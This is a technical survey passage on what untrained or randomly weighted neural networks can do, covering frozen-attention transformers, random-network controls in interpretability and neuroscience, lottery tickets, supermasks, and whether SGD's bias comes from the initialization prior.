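Freezing one part of a transformer at a time can show which part most needs training, which freezing every inner layer cannot do. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* In one version, the query and key weights, which determine the attention scores, stayed random while the value weights, MLPs and embeddings learned. Another version froze only the MLPs. A third, called MixiT, replaced the attention shares with a fixed random table, so each position mixed information from the others in the same way whatever the tokens were.

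| Model | Retrieval | Repeated retrieval | Error on Wikipedia text | Error on educational web text | Bits stored per trained weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 100% | 99.99% | 2.78 | 3.05 | 2.98 |
| Frozen queries and keys | 97.01% | 96.73% | 3.07 | 3.16 | 2.25 |
| Frozen MLPs | 100% | 99.89% | – | – | 1.13 |
| Fixed random mixing (MixiT) | 11.24% | 48.58% | 3.73 | 4.08 | 2.18 |

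The model with frozen queries and keys could still retrieve information because its attention scores depended on the tokens. It computes queries and keys by multiplying the current token vectors by fixed random matrices, and training can change those vectors until the scores are high for the right tokens. The model even formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In MixiT, the attention weights never depend on the tokens, so the model cannot look anything up.

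Dong and colleagues call the frozen version's language results competitive. Its perplexity on educational web text was about 12% higher than the fully trained model's, which supports this description. On Wikipedia it was about 34% higher, which fits the description less well.

Fixed mixing was enough for several other tasks. MixiT scored 100% on ten-digit addition. At judging whether restaurant and shop reviews were positive, it scored 92.6%, slightly ahead of the fully trained transformer at 90.6%. The order in which information moves between tokens probably matters little for sentiment, since individual words reveal most of it. Freezing the MLPs did the most damage to memorization, reducing storage per trained weight by more than half.

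In Zhong and Andreas's design, accuracy on ten-digit addition fell from 100% with two layers to 23.5% with eight. Dong and colleagues suggest that depth hurts because the vectors of different tokens become more alike as they pass through random layers, the same contraction that makes an untrained language model favor one token. In language models with frozen layers, the average covariance between token vectors rose from 0.002 with two layers to 0.054 with 32. MixiT, whose mixing table Dong and colleagues had scaled to prevent this, kept its accuracy at 16 layers. But its MLPs could learn, so the scaling may not be the only reason.

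### Random layers against pretrained ones

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) compares six layers from the middle of Gemma 4 31B, a language model from Google, with a six-layer random transformer of the same width. Both sets of layers stayed frozen, and only small parts at the input and output were trained. If random layers already contained most of the computation a task needs, the pretrained layers would do little better. The table shows the fraction of wrong bits on sequences of length 30, where guessing would give 0.5. Rule 90 updates a row of cells by setting each one to the XOR of its two neighbors.

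| Task | Random layers, two seeds | Pretrained layers |
|---|---|---|
| Copying bits | 0.283, 0.308 | 0.181 |
| Binary addition | 0.380, 0.379 | 0.209 |
| Rule 90 | 0.474, 0.493 | 0.252 |

The difference was larger on a task in which a simulated robot moved cubes. With one pretrained layer, the robot succeeded in 60% of attempts on average, but two of the three runs peaked at 96% and 88% while the third collapsed to zero. With a random layer of the same shape, all three runs failed, with an average success rate of about 1%.

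In Bektursun's experiment, training small parts around a random layer was not enough to learn the robot task. This result is narrower than Bektursun's conclusion that the architecture cannot learn the task without pretraining. A published method that trains its own network from scratch scores 74%, and the pretrained layers in the experiment had already learned a great deal from text.

The poor result on binary addition seems to conflict with the perfect scores of Zhong and Andreas. Their network had two layers and learned a separate vector for every token and position, while Bektursun's had six layers and fed in the bits through a single linear map. Either difference could explain the gap, so success with frozen layers depends heavily on what the trained parts can change.

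### A proof that random transformers are universal

Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) prove in *Fixed Universal Transformers* that, given suitable embeddings and wide enough vectors, a transformer with random inner weights can, with probability 1, exactly reproduce every transformer with a given number of layers, heads and entries per vector on all inputs. Only its input embedding has to change from one target transformer to the next.

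The case of one layer and one head shows how this works. Let X be the input, with one row per token. The target has query weights W_Q, key weights W_K, value weights W_V and output weights W_O. The random transformer has fixed matrices R_Q, R_K and R_V and a fixed output matrix U, and it first multiplies X by an embedding matrix E. The two transformers agree on every input if

E R_Q = W_Q,  E R_K = W_K,  E R_V U = W_V W_O

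The first two conditions make the attention shares equal, and the third makes the outputs equal. All three are linear equations in E. If each query has d entries, each token vector of the target has d_in entries, and each vector of the random transformer has m entries, then every row of E has m unknowns and must satisfy 2d + d_in equations. Because the matrices are random, these equations are independent with probability 1, so a solution exists whenever m is at least 2d + d_in.

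Every additional layer multiplies the number of equations. Information can reach the top through any sequence of heads, one from each layer, and the embedding must give the right result for each sequence. With H heads per layer and L layers, there are H^L of them. For two or more heads, the proof requires

m ≥ 2Hd(H^L − 1)/(H − 1) + H^L d_in

With two heads, three layers, d = 28 and d_in = 30, this gives a practical width of 1,024. With the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 heads and 12 layers, it gives a width of about 8 × 10¹⁵ numbers per token. Liu and colleagues also prove that any construction that copies the target's attention patterns needs a width of at least H^(L/2), which is about three million for the GPT-2 dimensions. The theorem is therefore useful in practice only for shallow transformers.

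The main theorem also doesn't establish whether training can find the right embedding. Liu and colleagues trained the embeddings and output layers of random attention-only transformers, the kind the theorem covers. On retrieval tasks with one to four successive lookups, these scored between 29% and 35%, where guessing gives 20%. A fully trained network of the same design scored 99.5% with three lookups. With residual connections and layer normalization added, the random transformers scored between 86% and 96%. The proof extends to residual connections but not to standard layer normalization, so a component the theorem doesn't cover greatly helped training find the solutions.

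### Flexibility and preference

Zhong and Andreas interpret their results to mean that random transformers already implement the algorithms, up to a choice of encoding. The universality proof makes this much less surprising, because if the same random layers can compute almost any function in a large class, their ability to compute addition does not make addition special. Liu and colleagues compare the embedding to a program and the frozen layers to a computer that runs it. The trained embedding specifies the function, and the random layers only have to be rich enough to compute it.

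Evidence about the function prior comes from weights that are not fitted to the task, whereas embedding-only training searches for an encoding that works. Its success shows that such an encoding exists and that gradient descent can reach it. To show that the frozen layers have a preference, an experiment would have to find that they favor one rule over another when both fit the training examples equally well.

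The modular addition results include a small test of this. The networks trained on 95% of all pairs of numbers, and the correct rule was one of many ways to fit them. With both ends trained, the networks learned the rule and answered every test question correctly. With only one end trained, they memorized many of the training pairs but learned nothing that carried over to the test. The random layers came from the same distribution in both cases, so the preference for the rule must come from the combination of the random layers, the trained parts and the optimizer.

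Freezing layers helps show which parts of a model need training. Models can still retrieve information when their query and key weights are frozen at random values, but not when the mixing of tokens is fixed. Retrieval therefore needs attention that depends on the tokens, but the weights that compute the attention scores don't have to be learned. Models memorize less well when most of their weights are frozen, whatever the architecture.

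### Random networks as controls for interpretability

Random networks can look surprisingly capable, so they make good controls for claims about what a network has learned from training. One such claim is based on sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting language models. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of features and rewrites each internal vector of the model as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then ask another language model to describe each feature in words and score the description by how well it predicts where the feature is active.

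Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights) and to copies with random weights. In many cases, especially in the larger models, the features of the random copies scored about as well as those of the trained ones. As a further control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance.

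Most features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A random transformer preserves much of the information about which token it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "cat" and another model can easily describe it. A high score for that description is correct, but it does not show that the transformer has learned anything about cats.

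Heap and colleagues object to using the average score as proof of learned computation. They do not deny that autoencoders can find more in trained models, and they note that other researchers extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead used a trained language model and made parts of the autoencoder random. One version froze the random weights that determine which features respond to a vector, and trained only the activation thresholds and the part that reconstructs the vector. This is close to random-feature learning. Other versions fixed each feature's direction or kept it near its random starting direction. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts,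 they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Their reconstructions were somewhat worse, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.85.

Korznikov and colleagues showed why such scores can mislead by testing four kinds of autoencoder on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones.

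### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

Neuroscientists also use untrained networks as controls when they compare artificial networks with the brain. The usual method, representational similarity analysis, measures how much the network's responses to each pair of images differ, and does the same for the brain's responses. It then checks whether the two sets of differences rank the pairs in the same order.

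Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, compared convolutional networks with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 photographs. An untrained network scored 0.053 for its match to V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, and the same network scored 0.022 after standard training. The difference disappeared when the comparison used images 32 pixels wide, the size the network had been trained on, instead of 224. The untrained network's higher score at 224 pixels therefore doesn't show that the architecture already captures early vision or that training makes the match worse.

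A companion paper, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), claimed that learning rules modeled on the brain preserve the match with V1 better than standard training does. Leutenegger withdrew that claim in August 2026. A software error had made the networks trained with two of these rules normalize each batch of test images separately, which hid the effect of training. After the fix, a network trained with one of the two rules lost more of its match with V1 than the standard network did. The August correction kept the claim that training lowers the match under every rule, but according to a later note, this result also depends on the method of analysis.

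In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) traced the untrained network's advantage to how the brain data were normalized. A scan divides the brain into small volumes called voxels, and some voxels respond more strongly than others to every image. Suppose the response to image i is gᵢ**p** + **s**ᵢ, where **p** is the pattern common to all images, gᵢ is the overall strength of the response and **s**ᵢ is specific to the image. Two strong responses both resemble **p**, so they correlate highly whatever the images show. If the analysis leaves **p** in the data, the measured differences mostly reflect response strength, which in V1 depends on an image's contrast.

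The differences between an untrained network's responses also depend heavily on how strong the responses are overall, more than in a trained network. This makes the untrained network's ranking of image pairs resemble the brain's, although it predicts the strength of V1's response to each image no better than the trained network does. Removing the common pattern reduced the untrained network's advantage from 0.030 to 0.005. A second dataset, with eight people, showed no advantage under its standard normalization, but when Leutenegger left the common pattern in, an advantage of 0.116 appeared, as predicted beforehand.

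Leutenegger also predicted each voxel's response directly from the network's features, a method unaffected by adding a constant to the voxel's responses. The trained network did better on this test in both datasets. In the first dataset, however, the untrained network kept a small advantage under a different measure of distance that the common pattern cannot affect, and this result remains unexplained.

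A much simpler control that recorded only brightness and local contrast across the image did better than both networks. In the second dataset, with each image divided into a 4-by-4 grid, the control's predictions correlated with V1 responses at 0.417, compared with 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one.

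## Lottery tickets, masks and wirings that work without weight training

One way to get useful behavior from a frozen random network is to train small parts around it. Another is to delete some of its connections by setting their weights to zero. A mask is the list of which weights to keep.

Three claims about such networks are easy to confuse. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a random network contains a small part that trains as well as the whole. The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is that it contains a part that performs the task without any change to its weights. The third claim, from work on weight-agnostic networks, is that some wirings perform a task with almost any weight, as long as all connections share the same one.

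### Winning tickets

Engineers can often delete over 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy. This is called pruning. If they then give the small network new random weights and train it from scratch, it usually does worse than the original. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that it can train well if it starts from its original starting weights. Their procedure has four steps:

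1. Draw random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights that ended up closest to zero.
4. Return the remaining weights to their saved starting values and train them again.

Repeating the cycle and deleting about 20% of the remaining weights each time gives smaller networks than pruning in a single round, but it can require 15 or more rounds of training. The sparse network is a winning ticket if it matches the full network's accuracy without needing more training steps.

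Frankle and Carbin pruned an MLP for MNIST that had 266,000 weights. With 21% of its weights left, it reached its lowest error on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, it was more than 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network, and with 3.6% left, or fewer than 10,000 weights, the two were about equally accurate. Small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 gained more, with the best tickets learning up to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks and reaching accuracy up to 3.5 percentage points higher.

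To test whether the starting weights mattered, the researchers kept the mask and drew new weights from the same distribution. With 21% of the weights left, the MNIST ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as these redrawn networks and was half a percentage point more accurate.

Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets moved farther during training than the other weights did. The original weights therefore helped as a good starting point for learning, not because they were already close to their final values. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but did not test, that SGD mainly finds and trains a well-initialized part of a full network.

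### Rewinding to a point early in training

Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets in two deeper convolutional networks, a VGG-19 and a small ResNet, when they trained with the usual step sizes. They succeeded only with smaller steps or with warmup, which means starting with tiny steps and gradually enlarging them.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, traced the failures to the randomness of SGD. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights but with the data in different random orders, ending with weights W₁ and W₂. Then they measured the error of networks with weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for values of α between 0 and 1. They called the original network stable if this error never rose more than two percentage points above the average error of the two trained copies.

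The small MNIST network was stable from its starting weights. In the larger networks, the error of the blends rose to the level of random guessing, so the order of the data had led the two copies to quite different solutions. At the highest levels of pruning, only the stable sparse networks matched the full ones. The table shows the accuracy of several networks that started from their original weights. ImageNet contains about 1.3 million labeled training photographs in 1,000 categories.

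| Network | Full network | Pruned, original weights | Same mask, redrawn weights | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MLP, MNIST | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| VGG-16 with warmup, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 73.1% |

The original weights clearly helped in the first two rows but made almost no difference in the last two, where even a random mask did nearly as well on ImageNet.

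Frankle and colleagues solved this problem by rewinding the remaining weights to their values at a point early in training instead of at the start. The sparse networks then matched the full ones. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, rewinding to step 500, or 0.8% of training, was enough. ResNet-50 needed five passes through the ImageNet data, or 5.5% of training, so its success is not evidence about random weights. Frankle and colleagues therefore stopped calling these networks winning tickets.

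Maene, Li and Moens (2021) showed in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* that large networks can be rewound to their starting weights if training is stable from the beginning. However, their experiments suggest that tickets retrain to the same regions of weight space that the full network had reached. They conclude that iterative magnitude pruning could not have found these tickets without first training the full network, which makes Frankle and Carbin's conjecture less convincing.

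### Supermasks

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) made a mask from a trained MNIST network and applied it to the network's original random weights, without retraining. The masked network classified nearly 40% of the digits correctly, compared with about 10% for the same random network with no mask or a random one. They called a mask that beats chance without weight training a supermask.

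Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that masking is itself a kind of training. Weights that end up near zero have usually moved toward zero during training, so pruning them, which sets them to zero, moves them in the direction that training would have. To test this, they froze the pruned weights at their starting values instead of at zero and retrained the networks, which generally did worse, except after very heavy pruning. When they set to zero only the pruned weights that had shrunk during training and froze the rest at their starting values, the networks did as well as when all the pruned weights were set to zero, or better after heavy pruning.

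The best masks made from trained networks kept weights that had become large without changing sign. Zhou and colleagues then trained the mask directly. They froze the weights, gave each one a probability of being kept, and used SGD to adjust those probabilities. In some runs, they also multiplied the remaining weights in each layer by a common factor to make up for the deleted ones. The table shows each method's accuracy at its best level of pruning.

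| Network | Mask from a trained network | Trained mask | Trained mask with rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Two convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| Six convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

### Edge-popup

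Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, replaced the probabilities with scores. Their method, edge-popup, gives every weight a score and uses only a fixed share of each layer's weights, those with the highest scores. Suppose a connection with weight w leads from unit u to unit v. If Z is the output of u, I is the weighted sum entering v, L is the error and α is the step size, the connection's score s changes by the rule

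s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · w · Z

A connection's score rises if a larger sum at v would reduce the error and the connection adds to that sum. Deleted connections also receive updates, so they can return to the network. SGD would change the weight by −α · (∂L/∂I) · Z, which is the score update without the factor w. Edge-popup thus uses almost the same information from the data as ordinary training.

Ramanujan and colleagues found that a random network with six convolutional layers and half its weights deleted did as well on CIFAR-10 as the same network with trained weights, provided the network was wide enough. Keeping 30% to 70% of the weights worked best. Accuracy also rose when they widened the network but kept the same number of weights, which gave the method more masks to choose from.

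The ImageNet experiments kept 30% of the weights and compared two initializations. One drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution, and the other gave all the weights in a layer the same size and random signs.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, masked, Gaussian weights | 7.6 million | 61.7% |
| ResNet-50, masked, random signs only | 7.6 million | 68.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50, masked, Gaussian weights | 20.6 million | 68.0% |
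| Wide ResNet-50, masked, random signs only | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-34, trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 million | 78.1% |

A masked random network matched a trained network of similar size, but it was 4.8 points behind the same architecture with trained weights. The initialization accounted for five to seven points, so the result depends on the initialization as well as the architecture and the mask.

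### Why a good mask almost always exists

Ramanujan and colleagues offer a rough argument for why such masks exist. If each of S masks has a tiny probability q of working, the probability that none works is about (1 − q)^S, which is very small because S is enormous. This assumes the masks are independent, although they all share weights. The formal proofs avoid this assumption by reproducing a trained network one weight at a time.

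Suppose the trained network has a weight of 0.62, and five random numbers are available: 0.83, −0.46, 0.29, −0.71 and 0.52. None is very close to 0.62, but adding three of them gives 0.83 − 0.71 + 0.52 = 0.64. For a target of −0.40, adding two of them gives 0.29 − 0.71 = −0.42. Five numbers have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, and each additional number doubles the count, while the range of the sums grows much more slowly. The typical gap between neighboring sums therefore shrinks by nearly half each time. Making the approximation ten times as accurate takes three or four more random numbers, because log₂ 10 is about 3.3.

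A network can form such sums if it has two random layers for every layer of the target. To approximate a target connection of weight w, the random network sends the input x through several intermediate ReLU units. Unit i receives x with random weight aᵢ and passes its result on with random weight bᵢ. For positive x, every unit with a positive aᵢ contributes aᵢbᵢx to the output, so the products aᵢbᵢ serve as the random numbers. The mask keeps a subset of these units whose products add up to approximately w. Units with negative aᵢ do the same for negative x.

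Pensia, Rajput and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, used this idea to show that the random network has to be wider than the target only by a logarithmic factor. An earlier proof by Malach and colleagues had required polynomial growth. In a version for one target layer with d₁ inputs and d₂ outputs, the random network succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε and an error of at most ε if its intermediate layer has at least

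n = C · d₁ · log(2d₁d₂/ε)

units, where C is a constant and the target's weights and inputs are suitably bounded. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 inputs and outputs, the logarithm is about 19. With 10,000 of each, it is about 24. Making the target ten times as wide therefore increases the relative cost by only about a quarter. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, describe later proofs that cover convolutional networks and others that need only one extra layer in total.

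Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to attention in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*. Pruning a single random matrix cannot in general reproduce an arbitrary target matrix, so copying the query and key weights separately would fail. But the attention score for two tokens with vectors **x** and **y** is **x**ᵀW_Q W_Kᵀ**y**, up to a scaling factor, so pruning only has to reproduce the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. The random query and key matrices serve as the two random layers that the subset-sum argument needs. The same works for the value and output weights. Attention therefore needs no extra layers, only larger query, key and value vectors. The proof also covers whole transformers without normalization layers.

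In a test with a single attention layer, the approximation error fell roughly as 0.8e^(−0.06n), where n is the number of entries in each key and value, so adding about 38 entries made the error ten times smaller. The proof uses unusually large query and key weights. Otsuka and colleagues also enlarged these weights about 2.8 times when they used edge-popup on random GPT-2 models. This improved the predictions on Wikipedia text, and the error approached that of trained models.

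### Finding the masks reliably

These proofs show that a good mask exists, but not how to find it. Pensia and colleagues note that finding an accurate mask is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every network. Edge-popup often succeeds, but the user must choose in advance what share of each layer to keep.

In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) searched for masks in a small random MLP using 5,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4%, depending on the share of weights kept in each layer.

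The alternative method adds one dummy score, tied to no weight, for every real score and keeps the top-scoring half of the combined list. If many dummies rank highly, few real weights remain, so the share of weights that each layer keeps can change during the search. For heavier pruning, the user sets one overall share instead of one for every layer. Accuracy then varied very little between seeds.

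Double-scoring improves on edge-popup mostly in reliability. When the researchers set both methods to delete 90% of the weights, double-scoring reached 82.7% accuracy and edge-popup 77.7%, but double-scoring had deleted only 81.3% of the weights. In a run where it actually deleted 90%, its accuracy was 78.0%, almost the same as edge-popup's.

Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, made the search smoother by multiplying each frozen weight by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1. A Wide ResNet-50 with random weights reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after they deleted 90.5% of its weights. They report that edge-popup reached the same accuracy with half the weights deleted. Swin-T, a transformer for images, reached 80% with half its random weights deleted, compared with 87.3% when fully trained.

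Tsayag and Lindenbaum call these the first such results for transformers, although Otsuka and colleagues had already tested random GPT-2 models. On MNIST, their method reached 96% accuracy, below the 97.8% that Zhou and colleagues had reached in 2019 with the same layer sizes.

### Wirings that work with one shared weight

A supermask works with one particular set of random weights. In 2019, Gaier and Ha looked for networks that depend much less on their weights. They gave every connection the same weight and searched for wirings that performed well for almost any value of that weight. Some of the resulting weight-agnostic networks can control simulated bodies.

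A unit that computes XOR shows how a wiring can work without weight training. Suppose its two inputs are +1 or −1, both connections have weight w, and the activation function takes the absolute value. The output is then |wx₁ + wx₂|, which is 2|w| when the inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. This holds for every nonzero w, so the wiring and activation function determine which inputs the unit separates, and the weight only affects the strength of the signal.

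With separate weights w₁ and w₂, the output is |w₁ + w₂| for equal inputs and |w₁ − w₂| for different ones. If the weights have opposite signs, the second number is larger, which reverses the unit's answer. With random signs this happens half the time, so on average the unit does no better than guessing.

The real weight-agnostic networks have the same weakness. Aladago and Torresani (2021) point out in *Slot Machines* that the networks' accuracy falls to chance when their connections have different random weights. When all the connections share one weight, the networks reach about 92% accuracy on MNIST, according to Ramanujan and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues' MLP reached 97.7% with trained weights.

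A weight-agnostic network is a strong example of an architecture that imposes a behavior, but the behavior comes from a search that tested wirings on the task. Standard architectures such as ResNet-50 did not come from such a search, so they may impose much less.

### Whether the ability was already there

Counting how much information a good supermask can contain is one way to test whether the random network already had the ability and the mask only uncovered it.

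A mask over N weights is a list of N yes-or-no choices, so it can store up to N bits. A mask that must keep exactly half the weights can still store almost N bits, and one that must keep 30% can store about 0.88N. At 30%, a mask for the 69 million weights of the Wide ResNet-50 can store about 61 million bits. Choosing one of 1,000 categories takes about ten bits, so the labels of all the ImageNet training photographs take up about 13 million bits, and the mask could in principle store them more than four times over. By comparison, choosing the best of a million random seeds uses at most 20 bits.

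Aladago and Torresani show that choosing weights matters more than deleting them. They keep every connection in a network and choose its weight from a short list of random values. With two values per connection, the choice stores one bit per weight, as much as a mask, and an MLP reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST. With eight values, the choice stores three bits, and accuracy rose to 98.2%. On CIFAR-10, a network with six convolutional layers and eight values per connection did better than the same network with trained weights.

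These counts are upper limits, and a mask need not use that capacity to memorize labels. Good supermasks also work on test images, so the search must have found rules that generalize. The architecture probably contributes to this, as it does in ordinary training. But "without training" is misleading, because SGD uses the labeled examples to make millions of other choices while the weights stay fixed.

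The same random weights can also serve very different tasks. Suppose a threshold unit with inputs of +1 or −1 has the random weights 0.6 and 0.5 and the offset −0.3. With all three numbers, it computes AND. Without the offset, it copies the first input, and without the first weight, it copies the second. With only the offset, it always outputs −1. The unit's function therefore depends on which numbers are kept as well as on their random values.

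The subset-sum proof for wide networks applies to any target network of a suitable size, including one that labels photographs of cats and dogs correctly and one that reverses every label. If the probability that no good mask exists is at most ε for each target, the random network contains masks for both with probability at least 1 − 2ε. As with trained embeddings, the existence of a good mask is therefore no evidence that the random network was biased toward the task.

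Random masks give a better idea of what the random network does by itself. In the FashionMNIST experiments of Christopherson and colleagues, random masks that deleted 90% of the weights scored 8.9%, about the same as guessing. Masks from SNIP and GraSP, two existing methods that choose masks quickly at the start of training, scored 9.5% and 11.3% before the remaining weights were trained and above 83% afterward. The double-scoring masks began at about 82% and ended at about 83%. A mask's score before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well the network will do after training.

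Zhou and colleagues found that winning tickets with redrawn weights trained about as well as the originals if every new weight had the same sign as the old one, even when all the weights in a layer had the same size. When they redrew the signs too, the tickets lost their advantage. This suggests that SGD has difficulty moving weights across zero in sparse networks. A random draw gives many weights a useful sign by chance, and pruning after training can select those weights by keeping the ones that became large.

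Frankle and Carbin suggested that a winning ticket's structure contains an inductive bias suited to its task, because their procedure relies heavily on the training data. A mask changes a network's connections, so it counts as part of the architecture, but it comes from the data, whereas an engineer chooses the layout beforehand.

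## How much of the starting bias survives training

A randomly initialized network's bias toward some functions matters in practice only if training preserves it. The strongest claim is that training preserves nearly all of it. Among the functions that fit the training data, SGD would find each one about as often as random weights produce it. If so, the architecture and initialization would explain most of a network's success on new data, and SGD would only be a fast way to find a function that fits.

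### Training as a random draw

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, express the claim with two probabilities. Suppose someone draws random weights again and again and keeps only the networks that label every example in a training set S correctly. For any function f that fits S, the share of these networks that compute f is

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the combined prior probability of all the functions that fit. This is Bayes' rule, hence the B. The other probability, P_SGD(f|S), is the share of training runs that end at f when every run starts from new random weights. If the claim held for the threshold unit worked out by hand earlier, SGD would end at the function that copies the first input in about 4 runs out of 7, the same share as random draws.

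Mingard and colleagues treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave every test item the same label. For each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks on a two-class task. They normally stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, then counted how often each set of test labels appeared. They estimated P_B from the Gaussian process that describes very wide random networks.

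The two probabilities correlated strongly for MLPs, convolutional networks and LSTMs, on data that included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. The correlation also held for Adam and three other optimizers. P_B varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude among functions that fit the training data. The most probable functions were simple, as the bound on P(f) would suggest, and made few test errors.

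Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias, though they found that the optimizer, batch size and step size had smaller effects. Changing the architecture affected the results through the prior, as expected. Adding max pooling to a convolutional network raised both P_B for the function with the fewest test errors and the probability that training with Adam would find that function.

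When probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude, two sets of them can correlate very well even if individual values differ by a factor of a thousand. A difference that large could easily change which of two good functions training usually finds. The Gaussian process is also exact only for infinitely wide networks, so the comparison leaves some doubt about networks of ordinary width.

### Guess-and-check

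Drawing random weights until a network fits the data avoids the approximation and samples from P_B exactly, whatever the width. Chiang and colleagues called this method guess-and-check in 2022. They used it to support the volume hypothesis, which holds that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new data take up far more volume than those that do badly. If so, a typical network that fits the training data also does well on new data, and SGD can find one without a special bias.

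The volume in question is the total across all regions of good weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that each region can be small, as long as there are enough of them with similar performance.

Chiang and colleagues found that guess-and-check did about as well as SGD on small tasks. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this agreement to poor starting weights. They trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 using 16 training images, and collected 2,000 networks that fit those images for each method. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues used, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

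Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network. Once the network labels the 16 images correctly, its scores are so large that the measured error is almost zero, and SGD practically stops changing the weights. Guess-and-check doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network never changes a label.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted all 16 training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. Networks that generalize as well as those SGD finds must therefore make up only a small part of the volume of weight space that fits the training images, at least with so few examples.

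Much of the improvement seems to come from the margin, the distance between an image and the nearest point where the network's label changes. Even after the network labels every training image correctly, SGD can reduce the loss further by increasing this distance. Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data, whereas Mingard and colleagues mostly stopped as soon as the network made no training errors. This may explain some of their disagreement, but probably not all of it, because after a single pass SGD's networks had margins similar to those of random networks and still did better on test images.

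Peleg and Hein then varied the architecture. Widening the layers improved SGD's results but left guess-and-check almost unchanged, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse, while SGD either got worse or stayed level. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training images. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, but they claim this only for very small training sets.

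Testing larger training sets would have taken too much computation. A function chosen uniformly at random from all possible functions labels n images from two classes correctly with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about one in 4.3 billion for 32 images. With ten classes, the probability is one in 10³⁰ for just 30 images.

### Whether more data closes the gap

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method from physics for measuring volumes this small to estimate how much of weight space has a given combination of training error and test performance. They call the logarithm of this volume entropy. Across four tasks, the most common test performance among networks with low training error generally matched or beat that of networks trained by SGD. The advantage over SGD was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared once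 the networks were wide enough. Peleg and Hein found the opposite, that SGD did better than typical networks with low training error.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suggest that the size of the training set explains the conflict. They studied small convolutional networks in which every weight is +1 or −1, and estimated g, the number of networks with each pair of training and test accuracies. Their method, the Wang-Landau algorithm, is a random walk through the possible networks:

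1. Flip a few weights and measure the new network's two accuracies.
2. Move to the new network with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if that ratio is above 1, using the current estimates of g.
3. Multiply the estimate for the walk's present pair of accuracies by a factor greater than 1, which makes a return less likely.
4. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and continue.

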